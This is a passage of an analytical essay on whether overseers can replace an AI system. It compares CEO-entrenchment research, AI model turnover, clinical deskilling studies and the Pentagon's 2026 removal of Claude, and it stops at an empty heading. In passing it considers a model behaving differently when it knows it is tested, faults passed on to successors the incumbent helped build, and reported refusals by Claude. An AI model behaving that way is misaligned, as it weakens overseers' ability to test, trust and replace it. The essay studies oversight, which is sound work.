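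Remesal and Lyman both studied whether independent boards find it easier to replace a CEO. Remesal found that in large companies, replacement costs 4% more where fewer directors are independent. In small companies, it costs more where more directors are independent, which is the opposite of what entrenchment predicts. He concludes that something else, such as a lack of suitable successors, must explain the cost there. Lyman estimates that replacement costs about 15% more for less independent boards. He agrees with Taylor that boards dismiss far too few CEOs, but his estimates suggest that adding independent directors would do little to increase dismissals. That fits what Coles and colleagues found about formal independence.

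### Departures that no one called dismissals

All these rates depend on telling dismissals from retirements, and companies don't have to give the true reason a CEO left. Schwartz-Ziv and Weisbach obtained private minutes of board meetings and found that boards had forced out some CEOs without any public sign of it. In *Performance-induced CEO turnover*, Jenter and Lewellen (2020) drop the distinction and instead estimate how many CEOs left who would have stayed if results had been good.

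Their reasoning starts from companies with excellent stock returns. Some CEOs leave these companies too, because they're old or ill or want to do something else, and Jenter and Lewellen assume that departures of this kind are just as common everywhere. Any additional departures at worse-performing companies must then be due to the worse performance. If P is the departure rate at some level of performance and P₀ the rate at the top, the rate of performance-induced departures is

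(P − P₀) / (1 − P₀)

Suppose 7% of CEOs leave in a year when their companies do very well, and 21% leave when their companies do very badly. The rate of performance-induced departures in the second group is (0.21 − 0.07) / 0.93, or about 15%. Dividing by 0.93 accounts for CEOs who were going to retire anyway but might also have lost their jobs over the results. Jenter and Lewellen also used a second method, estimating the two kinds of departure jointly.

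"Performance-Induced CEO Turnover" (Jenter and Lewellen) estimates that 38% to 55% of all CEO departures are caused by poor performance, depending on the method. That is about twice the share that earlier researchers counted as forced, and they had classed many of the remaining performance-induced departures as voluntary. The rate of supposedly voluntary departures rose from 6.8% a year in the top twentieth of performers to 13.7% in the bottom twentieth, which is hard to explain if those CEOs simply wanted to retire.

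This matters particularly for long-serving CEOs, because they tend to be old and the usual classification counts almost every departure at age 60 or older as a retirement.

| Years in office | Dismissals by the usual classification, per year | Performance-induced departures, per year |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 4.6% | 7.0% |
| 7 to 8 | 3.3% | 6.2% |
| 17 or more | 1.0% | 5.3% |

By the usual count, the risk of dismissal falls by more than three-quarters over a long tenure, which researchers have taken as a sign of growing entrenchment. By the other measure, it falls by about a quarter. This problem could affect Coles and colleagues' result, because they count nobody over 60 as dismissed. A CEO who has had time to fill the board is more likely to be over 60, and if poor results drive her out at 61, she isn't counted as dismissed, as if the board had done nothing. They checked that length of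 tenure alone didn't explain their result, but that check doesn't hold age constant.

Graham and colleagues avoid this problem by counting every change of CEO, whatever the reason. They still found that stock returns influence departures little more than half as much among CEOs with more than nine years in office. But they had no data on the CEOs' ages, and their sample goes back to the 1920s, when boards may have behaved differently.

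Jenter and Lewellen also found that CEO departures depend on the last three or four years of results, and that older results make no difference. If CEOs had a fixed ability that boards gradually discovered, as in the usual models, a board would give a profit from ten years ago as much weight as one from last year, and it would react less to new results over time. In fact, boards react about as strongly in a CEO's tenth year as in her first few. Similarly, Lyman estimates that about 40% of a board's initial uncertainty about its CEO remains after 15 years. In the previous section's example, directors stopped paying for reviews because a few good years had made them nearly certain about the CEO. If real boards never become that certain, they have less reason to stop their reviews.

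Jenter and Lewellen's evidence narrows the gap Taylor found but doesn't close it. If 38% to 55% of the roughly 12% of CEOs who leave each year go because of poor results, about 4.5% to 6.5% of all CEOs leave for that reason. That is two or three times Taylor's 2%, but at most half of the 13% he thinks shareholders would want. The comparison is rough, because the samples differ and Taylor's model would give a different benchmark if he fitted it to a higher dismissal rate.

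Jenter and Lewellen's measure also includes CEOs who chose to resign because things were going badly. They prefer this broader measure because it may not matter to shareholders who made the decision. It does matter for the comparison with AI, because a CEO can spare the directors an awkward vote by retiring early, while a hospital's diagnostic system will keep running until someone turns it off. The overseers of an AI system have to make every such decision themselves, so the narrower count of dismissals may be a better guide to how they would behave.

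### When a protected CEO does better

Suppose a retailer's CEO wants to rebuild the company's warehouses. The work will cost $20 million a year for two years and then save $30 million a year. Shareholders see two years of worse results and can't tell whether the cause is investment or incompetence. If the board dismisses CEOs after one bad year, a sensible CEO won't start the work. A CEO whose friends sit on the board can go ahead, and shareholders end up richer. If this argument is right, shareholders would have regretted some of the dismissals that Taylor finds missing.

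Boards react to performance that CEOs don't control. *CEO Turnover and Relative Performance Evaluation*, by Jenter and Fadi Kanaan, examined 875 dismissals and 2,490 voluntary departures from 1993 to 2009. Boards dismissed more CEOs when the whole industry's stock returns were poor and, to a lesser extent, when the whole market did badly. So boards may dismiss the wrong CEOs as well as too few, and dismissing more wouldn't make them choose better.

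The argument for protecting CEOs from removal seems right for companies that need long investments, but there is no estimate of how much protection they need, and the argument is convenient for any CEO who is doing badly. It also applies poorly to AI, as does the argument that job security attracts talent. An AI model won't neglect long-term investments out of fear for its position unless it has learned to care about keeping it. The warning about noise does apply to AI, because overseers who replace a system after one unlucky month go through the trouble of switching and may learn nothing.

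Comparisons between companies can mislead because companies choose their own boards. When Graham and colleagues compared different companies with each other, long CEO tenure seemed to reduce board independence by two-thirds more than when they followed each company over time. In data from 1996 to 2011, the first method shows a strong effect and the second shows none. Board independence also changes slowly. A company whose share of independent directors starts 20 percentage points above another's is still about 8 points above it 20 years later, so some of a CEO's leverage comes from whoever ran the company before her.

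Coles and colleagues had a way around this. The stock exchange rules that followed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 made some companies add independent directors, and since these directors arrived after the CEO, they counted as co-opted. The rules therefore raised the co-opted share for reasons that had nothing to do with how good the CEO was, and the results mostly held up. (This also means that a reform meant to strengthen boards may have handed some CEOs more friendly directors.)

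### Which CEOs stay too long

Nobody chooses when a CEO dies, so deaths offer a cleaner test of whether shareholders would have been better off without that CEO. Graham and colleagues studied 336 cases where a CEO died or left because of serious illness, measuring the change in the company's share price from two trading days before the announcement to two days after. The price hardly moved for ordinary CEOs, but did 3.1 to 3.9 percentage points better when the departing CEO had served for at least 11 years, chaired the board or founded the company.

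They point out that this is close to Taylor's 3%, but the two numbers measure different things. Taylor's is the average gain across all companies if every board lost its reluctance to fire its CEO. Theirs is the difference between how share prices react to the deaths of powerful CEOs and to the deaths of other CEOs. Anyone who believes that shareholders misread noise also has little reason to trust share prices, which reflect the opinions of those same shareholders.

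Other studies of CEO deaths have conflicting results for founders. Jenter, Matveyev and Roth found that share prices fall when a founder who is still CEO dies, but rise if the founder was old. Salas found that prices rise after the deaths of older, long-serving and founding CEOs only if the company had been doing badly in the years before.

Salas's result matters most for the argument about AI because it separates CEOs who are successful from those who used to be. It fits Graham and colleagues' finding that after a company has outperformed most others for three years, a bad result has little effect on whether the CEO leaves. That protection is probably at least partly deserved, since three good years are evidence of ability. According to Jenter and Lewellen, it wears off after three or four years. The chair and the board seats filled by people who joined under the CEO don't expire in the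 same way, so she keeps these gains if results turn bad.

The CEOs whom boards keep too long are therefore probably those who performed well some years ago, at companies too small to attract public attention. How common they are depends on whether Taylor or Jenter and Lewellen are right, but they were probably less common by 2006 than in 1980. Boards' reluctance to replace CEOs does raise the pay of able ones, but that doesn't mean boards can't replace them. Lyman estimates that this reluctance adds $907,000 a year to the pay of a CEO in the top fifth for ability and $45,000 to that of one in the bottom fifth.

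The parallel for AI systems would be a hospital that keeps using a diagnostic system for some years after a rival system has overtaken it, because the people who would have to replace it are the ones who bought it or came to work with it. The hospital could plausibly lose money and some patients this way, but it would be far from losing the power to replace the system.

The evidence is much less useful for a system that still performs well but that its overseers have begun to distrust. Nearly all of these researchers measure how boards respond to bad results. Taylor's additional signal could include a director's private doubts, but it doesn't separate them from market share and everything else in the signal. In the data, the hardware chain's board would appear to have no reason to act, even though the CEO who doubled its sales may be inflating the inventory.

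## Whether a comparable successor is available

In Hermalin and Weisbach's model, a CEO's leverage comes from the gap between her and the best available candidate, so whether the hardware chain's directors act on their doubts depends partly on who else could run the chain.

Mobbs (2013), in *CEOs Under Fire*, studied companies where a strong candidate for CEO already sat on the board. Senior executives often serve on their own company's board, and researchers usually assume that they side with the CEO, their boss. Mobbs singled out those who also sat on other companies' boards, a sign that outsiders rated them highly. These executives were more likely to become CEO. Where a company had one, forced turnover depended more on accounting results, and the CEO's pay depended more on the share price. The way companies choose which executives become directors could explain this pattern, but it persisted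 when Mobbs accounted for that choice.

Graham and colleagues never count an executive on the board as independent, so a board that makes a strong deputy a director looks weaker by their measure, but it may be better placed to dismiss its CEO. However, Mobbs measured how boards respond to poor results, and the hardware chain's results are excellent. A good deputy would make it easier for the directors to act on their suspicion, but someone would still have to raise it.

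The possible successors to an AI system are newer versions, other suppliers' models and people. They differ in how well they do the work and how likely they are to share the incumbent's faults.

### What a better successor does to the threshold

The replacement threshold is p* = (A × T + C + E) / L, where A is the incumbent's yearly advantage over the successor. If the successor is better, A is negative and the threshold falls. The table keeps the earlier made-up figures, with a $1 billion loss if an untrustworthy incumbent stays, two more years of service and no overseer reluctance.

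| Successor's performance | A × T | Threshold if switching costs $30m | Threshold if switching costs $180m |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| $10m a year worse | $20m | 5% | 20% |
| Equally good | 0 | 3% | 18% |
| $10m a year better | −$20m | 1% | 16% |
| $20m a year better | −$40m | below 0 | 14% |

A threshold below zero means the overseers should switch even if they are certain the incumbent is trustworthy. An organisation that depends little on its AI system soon reaches that point as successors improve. For one that depends heavily on it, the threshold barely changes, because the switching cost is much larger than the value a better successor adds in two years.

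A good successor removes the leverage that the CEO has in Hermalin and Weisbach's model. If overseers still fail to replace the system, the reason must be the switching cost, their reluctance, or an underestimate of the danger.

### How long a model stays ahead

The research organisation Epoch AI combines AI models' results on many tests into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. According to its *The Epoch Brief* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-4 topped the index for roughly a year after its release in March 2023. The next longest lead, by OpenAI's o1, lasted just over three months, according to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*. The lead has changed 17 times since Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus overtook GPT-4 in February 2024, and the median lead lasted about seven weeks.

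Customers go on using models that are no longer the best, so a model that loses the lead isn't necessarily replaced. But if a rival overtakes the best model within weeks, that model's advantage over the next best, and so its leverage, was probably small.

Not all 17 changes gave customers a new supplier. OpenAI made four of the first five models in Epoch AI's table of record-setting reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, and Google DeepMind made the other. A customer that distrusted OpenAI from September 2024 to the middle of 2025 had fewer alternatives than one might infer from the number of new records.

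A customer that distrusts every leading developer can run an open-weight model, one whose developer has published the weights, on its own computers. Epoch AI earlier estimated that the best of these models trailed the best closed ones by three months on its index. Its estimate for the period since January 2026 is four months, or 8 points, about the difference between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. The top score has risen by 14 points a year since late 2024, so 8 points would normally take nearly seven months to gain, which is longer than Epoch's estimate but still well under a year.

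The lag is longer on some skills. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists two recent estimates. In October 2026, the best open-weight model in cybersecurity, Z.ai's GLM-5.3, scored about as well as the best closed models had 6 to 7 months earlier. In September, open-weight models were about 7 months behind on a test of reasoning about photographs of half-built IKEA furniture.

Public benchmarks may also make open-weight models look better than they are. *How far behind are open models*, a post on the forum LessWrong, compared public benchmarks with private ones and concluded that the public ones understate the gap by almost a factor of two. The post describes its data as imperfect, and the correction might not apply to Epoch's index. If it does, a customer that fell back on an open-weight model would be closer to eight months behind than four.

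Most customers could accept a return to an earlier standard of performance. A hospital that was content with its system last spring, for example, would lose little by going back to that standard. The loss could be far more serious for the armies in *Superintelligence Strategy*, which have to match their opponents, and for a bank defending itself against attackers who use the newest models.

The quick turnover of leading models since 2024 also depends on several developers keeping pace with one another. GPT-4's year at the top shows that one developer can get well ahead. If AI systems come to do much of the research behind their successors, a developer with a small lead might be able to widen it, and its model would then have the leverage of a CEO whom no candidate can match.

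### Models that leave on schedule

Developers also routinely withdraw old models. Anthropic's policy is to give customers at least 60 days' notice before it retires a public model. It released Claude 3.5 Sonnet in June 2024 and retired it in October 2025. OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT in 2026 although some users objected.

A CEO stays until somebody acts, whereas a model with a retirement date is retired unless the developer changes its mind. Nobody has to raise the awkward subject of replacement, so overseers' reluctance has much less chance to matter. The closest equivalent in a company is perhaps a compulsory retirement age.

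A retirement date also makes it cheaper for a customer to leave early. Suppose an incumbent is worth $10 million a year more to a customer than its successor, and switching costs $30 million. If keeping the incumbent for one more year let the customer avoid the switching cost altogether, the threshold would be 4%. But if the developer is going to retire the model in a year, the customer will have to pay the $30 million anyway. By switching now, it gives up only the $10 million, so the threshold falls to about 1%.

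Customers don't set these retirement dates, however. A developer that distrusted its own best-selling model might lose a lot of revenue by retiring it early, and a developer that profited from an old model could delay its retirement. Routine retirement is also weak evidence of how overseers behave when they have doubts, because the successor is usually better and the change would make sense even without doubts. A much better test would be a customer that gave up its supplier's best model for one seven months behind because it no longer trusted the supplier.

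### What a high score leaves out

An index score measures how well a model does on tests, but an incumbent also has a record in the job. For example, a hospital may have reviewed 10,000 of its system's recommendations and found three errors, a rate of 0.03%. The successor scores higher on the index but has never worked there. To be 95% confident that the successor's error rate is below 0.03%, the hospital would have to check about 10,000 of its recommendations and find no errors, because a system with exactly that error rate would get through 10,000 cases without a mistake about 5% of the time. At 200 recommendations a day, the check would take 50 days. The median leading model has stayed on top for about that long, so a higher-scoring model might come out just as the hospital finished.

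Overseers can evaluate a successor AI system faster than a board can evaluate a CEO candidate, who can't rerun the years the current CEO has managed. A hospital, for example, can run last year's cases through the successor in an afternoon, or have both systems assess the same patients for a month.

Tests of this kind measure accuracy, but they are much less informative about whether the successor is trustworthy, since a model might behave differently when it can tell it is being tested, or have a fault that appears only in rare situations. On Christiano's account, the incumbent's record has nearly the same weakness. The hospital knows a lot more about the incumbent's accuracy than about the successor's, but perhaps only a little more about the incumbent's trustworthiness than about the successor's.

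A model's score can also be a poor guide to what it adds to people's work. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reviewed research on how AI affects doctors' diagnoses and found one randomised trial of open-ended diagnostic reasoning. GPT-4 scored 92% on its own, while doctors scored 76% with access to it and 74% without. Replacing GPT-4 with a model that scored 87% or 97% would probably have made little difference to the doctors' scores in that setting. Overseers who look only at models' scores may therefore overestimate what they would lose by accepting a slightly weaker successor.

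The incumbent may also be worse than its overseers believe. Sánchez cites a model for predicting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. Hospitals were already using the model, but its overseers had no good record of how well it worked. When outside researchers tested it, it scored 0.63 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

### Successors that the incumbent helped to build

A new version from the same developer is the easiest successor to adopt, but the incumbent may have done much of the work of building it. In *When AI builds itself* (June 2026), Anthropic reported that its Claude models wrote over 80% of the code it merged into its own software in May 2026, up from the low single digits before February 2025. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development, under human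 supervision, up from under 1% in February.

Both figures are the company's own, and it used its own models to rate who had led the work. Neither measures how much Claude shaped its successors' behaviour. Most code at an AI company has nothing to do with a model's values, and a model that writes a program to a researcher's specification may have little influence on the result. But the direction is clear enough, and the closer the incumbent's work comes to choosing training examples and writing the tests that a new version must pass, the more easily a fault could carry over. This could happen without any intention, because the tests a model writes probably share its blind spots. If the model also preferred its own product line, that would be a further reason for concern.

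The corporate equivalent would be a CEO who chose her deputy, trained him and wrote the appraisal the board reads before appointing him. The executives Mobbs studied had at least one outside endorsement, because other companies wanted them as directors.

In the replacement formula, this raises q, the probability that the successor has the same fault. Suppose the overseers think there is a 12% chance that the incumbent is untrustworthy, so keeping it has an expected loss of $120 million. The table compares the ways of replacing it, again using made-up figures and assuming the overseers are not reluctant to replace it.

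| Successor | Chance of the same fault (q) | Cost of replacing (A × T + C) | Expected loss that remains | Net gain from replacing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| New version from the same developer | 10% | −$10m | $100m | $30m |
| Equally good model from another supplier | 4% | $30m | $40m | $50m |
| People | 0 | $300m | 0 | −$180m |

The new version is worth its cost because it does the work better. Overseers are right to prefer it to the incumbent, but they still carry $100 million of the original $120 million expected loss. Changing suppliers is slightly better here. If changing suppliers cost more than $50 million, the new version would be the better choice, even though it leaves most of the danger in place. An organisation could upgrade every year, and appear to replace its AI system easily, without ever removing the fault that worried it.

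Overseers could also go back to an older version if the developer has kept the weights. A Claude model from before February 2025 was built when Claude wrote only a few percent of Anthropic's code, and later models can't have passed anything on to it. It might still share faults that come from the developer's methods. It would also be less capable. The leading scores on Epoch's index rise about 14 points a year, so it would now be more than 20 points behind, nearly three times the gap between open-weight and closed models.

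### Returning the work to people

People wouldn't share the incumbent's fault, but returning the work to them can take much more labor and worsen results, even if they have forgotten nothing. Sánchez describes a Swedish trial in which AI-supported reading of mammograms found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, against 5.0 with the standard method, in which two people read each scan. The AI also cut the reading work by 44%. A clinic that reduced its staff to match would need almost 80% more reading time to go back, and would probably find fewer cancers afterwards. Its C and A in the formula would therefore both be large.

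Loss of skill would add to this. *The enrichment paradox* reports a 21% fall in endoscopists' detection rate, a figure from *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025). In late 2021, four Polish clinics introduced an AI tool that marks possible growths on the screen during a colonoscopy, then used it on some days and not on others. The researchers compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before the tool arrived with those done without it in the three months after, leaving out each clinic's first 100 procedures so that the doctors could get used to it. The 19 doctors had been in practice for an average of more than 27 years.

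Before the AI tool arrived, the doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 patients. After it arrived, they found one in 22.4% of 648 patients seen on days without AI. The difference of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5) remained after adjustment for age and sex.

The AI tool wasn't the only thing that changed between the two periods the study compares. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme in January 2022, which freed the clinics to take more patients from their waiting lists, and the number of procedures rose from 795 to 1,382. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted in Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths*, suggested that the heavier workload might explain the fall in detection rate. He also doubted that doctors with 27 years of experience could lose a skill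 in three months, and thought they might have changed their habits instead.

The results on days with AI support his caution. Doctors using the tool found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, a lower rate than before it was introduced, though the difference could be chance. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that AI tools may look better in trials than they are because the doctors in the comparison group have become worse. It seems at least as likely that the patients or working conditions were different in the second period. Five of the 19 doctors also account for about two-thirds of the fall, and detection rates fell most at the clinics where they had been highest, which could be because those earlier rates were high by chance.

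If the fall does reflect lost skill, it casts doubt on the usual remedy of regular practice without AI. *The enrichment paradox* recommends doing 20% of tasks without AI, and in a letter to the journal, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) recommend periods of deliberate practice with the AI off. But the Polish doctors were already doing 47% of their colonoscopies without AI when their detection rate fell. Either that much practice wasn't enough, or the fall had another cause. In their reply, Budzyń and two co-authors wrote that they had designed the study to generate hypotheses, not to settle the question.

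A Norwegian trial tested what happens when the AI is taken away for good, which is closer to what returning the work to people would involve. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without an AI tool, then with one, then without it again. The six experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres in 28.3% of colonoscopies before the AI was introduced and 27.2% after it was removed. The rate for the seven less experienced doctors rose from 31.9% to 36.3%, but the rise disappeared once the researchers adjusted for which doctor had done each colonoscopy.

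Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the Polish doctors were less attentive on days without AI because they were still using it on other days, and that the effect wears off once the tool is gone. If so, an organisation that returned work to people might see only a temporary dip in quality.

The Norwegian trial's range of plausible results for experienced doctors excludes a fall as large as the Polish estimate but not a smaller one, and the two studies measured different things. The tool also didn't help the experienced doctors while they had it, so they had little reason to rely on it. Both studies were short compared with the ten years a hospital might use a system. The Polish study covered six months, and the Norwegian doctors were on average one to two years into the trial by its last phase. Sánchez, whose review searched the literature up to August 2026, treats the loss of unassisted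 skill as an early signal that rests on the Polish study alone.

Colonoscopy is also one of the easier cases, because the doctor still does the whole procedure and the tool only draws boxes on the screen. The risk is probably greater where a system does the entire task and people only approve the result. *The oversight paradox*, a World Economic Forum opinion article, gives the plausible but unmeasured example of a lawyer who spends two years reviewing AI-drafted contracts and gradually gets worse at noticing what is missing from them.

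If it is right, though, the damage also affects organisations that want to keep using AI. A firm whose lawyers can no longer spot a missing clause can't easily tell whether a new version or another supplier's model drafts better contracts than its current one. It would have to rely on benchmark scores or an AI system's assessment.

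## The cost of switching and the reluctance to switch

Taylor attributed most of the apparent cost of replacing a CEO to directors' reluctance rather than the real cost of switching. Nobody has estimated this split for AI systems, but since 2025 two large organisations have each withdrawn a model that many people wanted to keep. The Pentagon's main difficulty was the work its staff and contractors had built around the model, while OpenAI's was its users' attachment to the model.

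### Spending that pays only under the incumbent

A CEO can make herself expensive to replace even if she has no allies on the board. Shleifer and Vishny (1989), in *Management Entrenchment*, show how she can do this by spending the company's money on manager-specific investments, which are worth more under her than under any successor. A secretary does the same on a small scale by inventing a filing system that nobody else can follow.

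Their main example is a railroad with spare cash and a CEO who is better at running railroads than anyone else the board could hire. She can pay the cash out as dividends or spend it on the track. In the example's made-up figures, shareholders would do best if she spent $100 million, but she is thinking of spending $225 million. Once the track is in place, she can bargain for pay equal to half the difference between what the railroad earns under her and what it would earn under the best replacement.

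| | She spends $100m | She spends $225m |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Earnings under her | $200m | $300m |
| Earnings under the best other candidate | $160m | $240m |
| Difference | $40m | $60m |
| Her pay | $20m | $30m |
| Left for shareholders after track and pay | $80m | $45m |

The extra $125 million of track brings in only $100 million, so it wastes $25 million. It also raises her pay by $10 million, so shareholders lose $35 million in total. If she owns 1% of the shares, she bears $350,000 of that loss, far less than her $10 million raise.

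Once she has spent the money, the board has good reason to keep her, even if it realises that she spent too much. The railroad would now earn $60 million less under someone else, compared with $40 million less before the spending. In the replacement formula, she has raised A, the incumbent's advantage over the successor.

Spending protects a CEO from being replaced only if a successor can't undo it. Hiring 500 extra workers would protect her very little, because the next CEO could dismiss them. A specialised plant that the company could sell only at a heavy loss would protect her much better.

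Shleifer and Vishny's evidence is indirect. For example, the shares of companies that announce acquisitions often fall, as one would expect if some CEOs overpay for businesses that suit their own skills. They concede that CEOs might simply enjoy running bigger companies, and that this would be extremely difficult to rule out with data.

### Fitting the work to the model

A customer's staff may accidentally entrench an AI system, even though the system, unlike a CEO, doesn't decide how the organization spends money. They learn to word instructions so that this model follows them, write software that depends on its style of answer, and get security approval for it. This work is worth more with the current system than with a successor.

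The railroad's CEO overspends because she gains from being hard to replace. Staff who build their work around a model may gain nothing from keeping it, but they could still build too much around it, because someone else will have to redo that work if the model is replaced. Suppose a team spends $10,000 on a workflow built around the current model and gets $30,000 of use out of it, a gain of $20,000. If there is a 60% chance that the organisation later changes models, and rebuilding the workflow would then cost $40,000, the expected cost of rebuilding is $24,000 and the organisation loses $4,000 on average. The team won't do the rebuilding, so it sees only the $20,000 gain.

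The model's developer does gain when customers find it hard to leave, and it can design tools that work only with its own models. This puts it in a good position to raise its prices or insist on its terms, much as the railroad's CEO can demand higher pay and more freedom to run the company her way. The system itself may have no wish to stay, but the developer negotiates with the customer and has a strong interest in keeping the system in place.

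This gives less protection the more easily the customer can reverse it. Instructions are just text, and the successor can probably help rewrite them. A security approval is more like the specialised plant, because approval of one model is of little use for the next.

Head offices often limit such spending by giving each division a fixed investment budget, or by demanding a higher return than the money costs the company. Shleifer and Vishny think this is partly to stop managers from making themselves irreplaceable, though it also blocks some good projects. An AI customer could likewise require any workflow built for a single model to earn enough to cover both building and rebuilding it. The team's workflow would fail that test, because it brings in $30,000 and building it twice would cost $50,000.

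### The Pentagon removes Claude

In late 2024, Anthropic's Claude became the first advanced AI model approved for the Pentagon's classified networks. Analysts used it to search large quantities of intelligence, and programmers used it to write code. It also worked inside Maven Smart System, a military data platform run by Palantir. According to a BBC report carried in Spanish by Prensa Libre, analysts passed data from Maven to Claude and other models for tasks such as identifying possible targets.

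In early 2026, the Pentagon and Anthropic fell out over the terms of use. The Pentagon held that the military must be able to use the technology for all lawful purposes, and that a supplier must not restrict its lawful use of a critical capability. Anthropic held that its contracts should rule out mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons, and that these limits did not affect operational decisions.

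When talks failed, the government ordered Claude's removal and designated Anthropic a supply chain risk, which lets it exclude the company's products on security grounds.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
| --- | --- |
| 27 February | President Trump orders the government to stop using Anthropic's products, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gives the Pentagon six months |
| 3 March | Hegseth formally determines that Claude is a supply chain risk |
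| 6 March | The Pentagon's chief information officer orders removal within 180 days |
| 27 August | Six months have passed since the first order |
| 2 September | The 180 days end |
| 10 September | A senior official says about 90% of the move is complete |
| 5 October | The Pentagon says it "has ceased the use of Anthropic products" |

Accounts of these dates differ. MyJoyOnline's *Pentagon stops using Anthropic AI tools after blacklisting company, BBC told* puts the designation in February and the deadline in late August. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), which summarises a court opinion, gives the March dates in the table, and these put the deadline in early September. The two are compatible, because Hegseth announced the measures on 27 February and his department put them into legal form the following week. By either count the Pentagon was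 about five weeks late, and the removal took just over seven months. (MeriTalk makes it eight.)

It was still much faster than Joe Saunders, who runs the government contractor RunSafe Security, had forecast. In March he told Reuters, in a story carried by Air Force Times, that certifying a replacement system could take 12 to 18 months. But the Pentagon had a head start. According to Michigan Public's *President Trump bans U.S. government from using Anthropic* (2026), Elon Musk's xAI had won approval for classified work the same week as the order. OpenAI announced its own deal for classified networks within hours of the order.

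### What took seven months

A source close to Palantir told Scientific American that it was simple to take out one model and install another. According to the magazine's article *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?*, the surrounding work is slower because staff have to disconnect each integration separately and the replacement must pass security reviews before it can be used on a classified system. Lauren Kahn, a former Pentagon official now at Georgetown University, said that even installing Microsoft Office there takes months.

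Maven was one of the harder parts of the switch. Palantir had used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, to build many of its instructions and workflows, so it had to rebuild parts of its software as well as change the model. Other developers had built agents (programs that carry out tasks on their own) to sift through data, and they stood to lose them. One official told Reuters that some staff had gone back to searching data by hand in Excel.

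Changing models also has a drawback that wouldn't appear in any budget. People who have used a model for months know what mistakes to look for. Kahn worried that they would keep checking for Claude's mistakes while the new model made different ones.

Some of the delay was deliberate. A Pentagon technologist told Reuters that some staff were "slow-rolling" the change because they were still building things with Claude. The chief information officer of one federal agency also planned to move slowly, betting that the government and Anthropic would settle before the deadline. Contractors debated whether to switch to a rival quickly or to remove Claude in a way that would let them bring it back.

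Unlike a reluctant company board, the people at the top wanted this change. Hegseth had publicly called the supplier a risk, so backing down would probably have embarrassed him more than going ahead. The staff below him were stalling, and they had to be careful about it. One official said people were complying because "no one wants to end their career over this". A hospital manager would have a much weaker threat to use against senior doctors who resisted giving up a system they liked.

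It's hard to tell how much of the seven months was necessary work and how much was reluctance to switch. Kahn blamed integration, but the BBC described the reason for the missed deadline as unclear. Nobody in these reports attributes the delay to anything Claude did. According to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), the appeals court did cite Claude's reported refusals of some tasks, which Anthropic had since resolved, but as part of the case for excluding the model.

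Organisations that depended less on Claude moved faster. Capital Brief's *Defence tech companies drop Claude after Pentagon blacklists Anthropic* reports that within days, ten start-ups backed by one investment firm had stopped using Claude for defence work and were replacing it. *Pentagon officially defines Anthropic as ‘supply chain risk’* (O'Brien and Toropin, 2026) reports that Lockheed Martin, a far larger company, said it expected "minimal impacts" because no part of its work depended on a single supplier's model.

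Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, told reporters that relying on one model had been a mistake regardless of the dispute, because any supplier might fall behind (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*).

### How complete the removal was

Michael also said on 10 September that all the Maven work had moved to other models "months ago". The BBC's sources said the military was still using Claude in the last week of September or the first days of October, including in operations against Iran. They also described Claude's role in Maven, but the BBC doesn't say when it had that role, so both accounts could be true.

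The October statement may have been too broad. On 20 November, a CNBC interviewer asked Michael whether the Pentagon used Claude at all. He answered, "Not for sort of war activities, not for our supply chain activities" (quoted in Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk*, 2026), which does not rule out other uses.

The staff who bet on Claude's return might also prove right. In August, a federal judge in California ruled for Anthropic, finding that one of two designations was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's public statements. In September, an appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one, saying the Pentagon had "ample support" for its security concerns. Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* (Foretek, 2026) reports that the government opposed the request on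 18 November.

Even so, this is close to the harder test of practical power, because the Pentagon gave up a model that many of its staff considered the best available, without complaining about its work. The replacements may not have been much worse. Michael said that Maven users preferred newer versions of ChatGPT to Claude and found xAI's Grok faster than both. In March, however, a contractor told Reuters that Grok often gave inconsistent answers to the same question. Michael was defending a policy, the contractors had work to protect, and neither side offered measurements.

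The case is a less useful guide for overseers who only suspect that a model has hidden faults. They have to act on uncertain evidence, whereas the Pentagon objected to contract terms it could read. The Pentagon's leaders also had the President's backing and the power to end careers. Less determined overseers might never have started the same work.

### What a slow replacement does to the threshold

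The Pentagon called Claude a security risk and then used it for another seven months, including in a war. This can be sensible when replacement is slow, even though it looks inconsistent.

Consider again the organisation that depends heavily on its AI system. Replacing the system costs $200 million: $180 million for the switch and $20 million for two years with a slightly worse successor. An untrustworthy system would cause a loss of $1 billion. If the change were instant, the threshold would be 20%. But suppose the change takes seven months, and the harm is equally likely to come at any time in the two years. Replacement then prevents only 17 of the 24 months' expected loss, and the threshold rises to about 27%. If the change took 18 months, the top of Saunders's range, the threshold would be 74%.

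The organisation could also turn the system off at once and manage without it until the replacement is ready. If that costs an extra $20 million a month, the seven-month wait costs $140 million. This is worthwhile only if the chance that the system is untrustworthy is above 48%. If the chance is between 27% and 48%, the organisation does best to order the replacement and keep using the current system until the replacement is ready.

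These numbers assume that an untrustworthy system is no more likely to cause harm after the order than before it. They also leave out the possibility that the overseers change their minds during those months, as some Pentagon staff hoped they would.

### Loyalty to the incumbent

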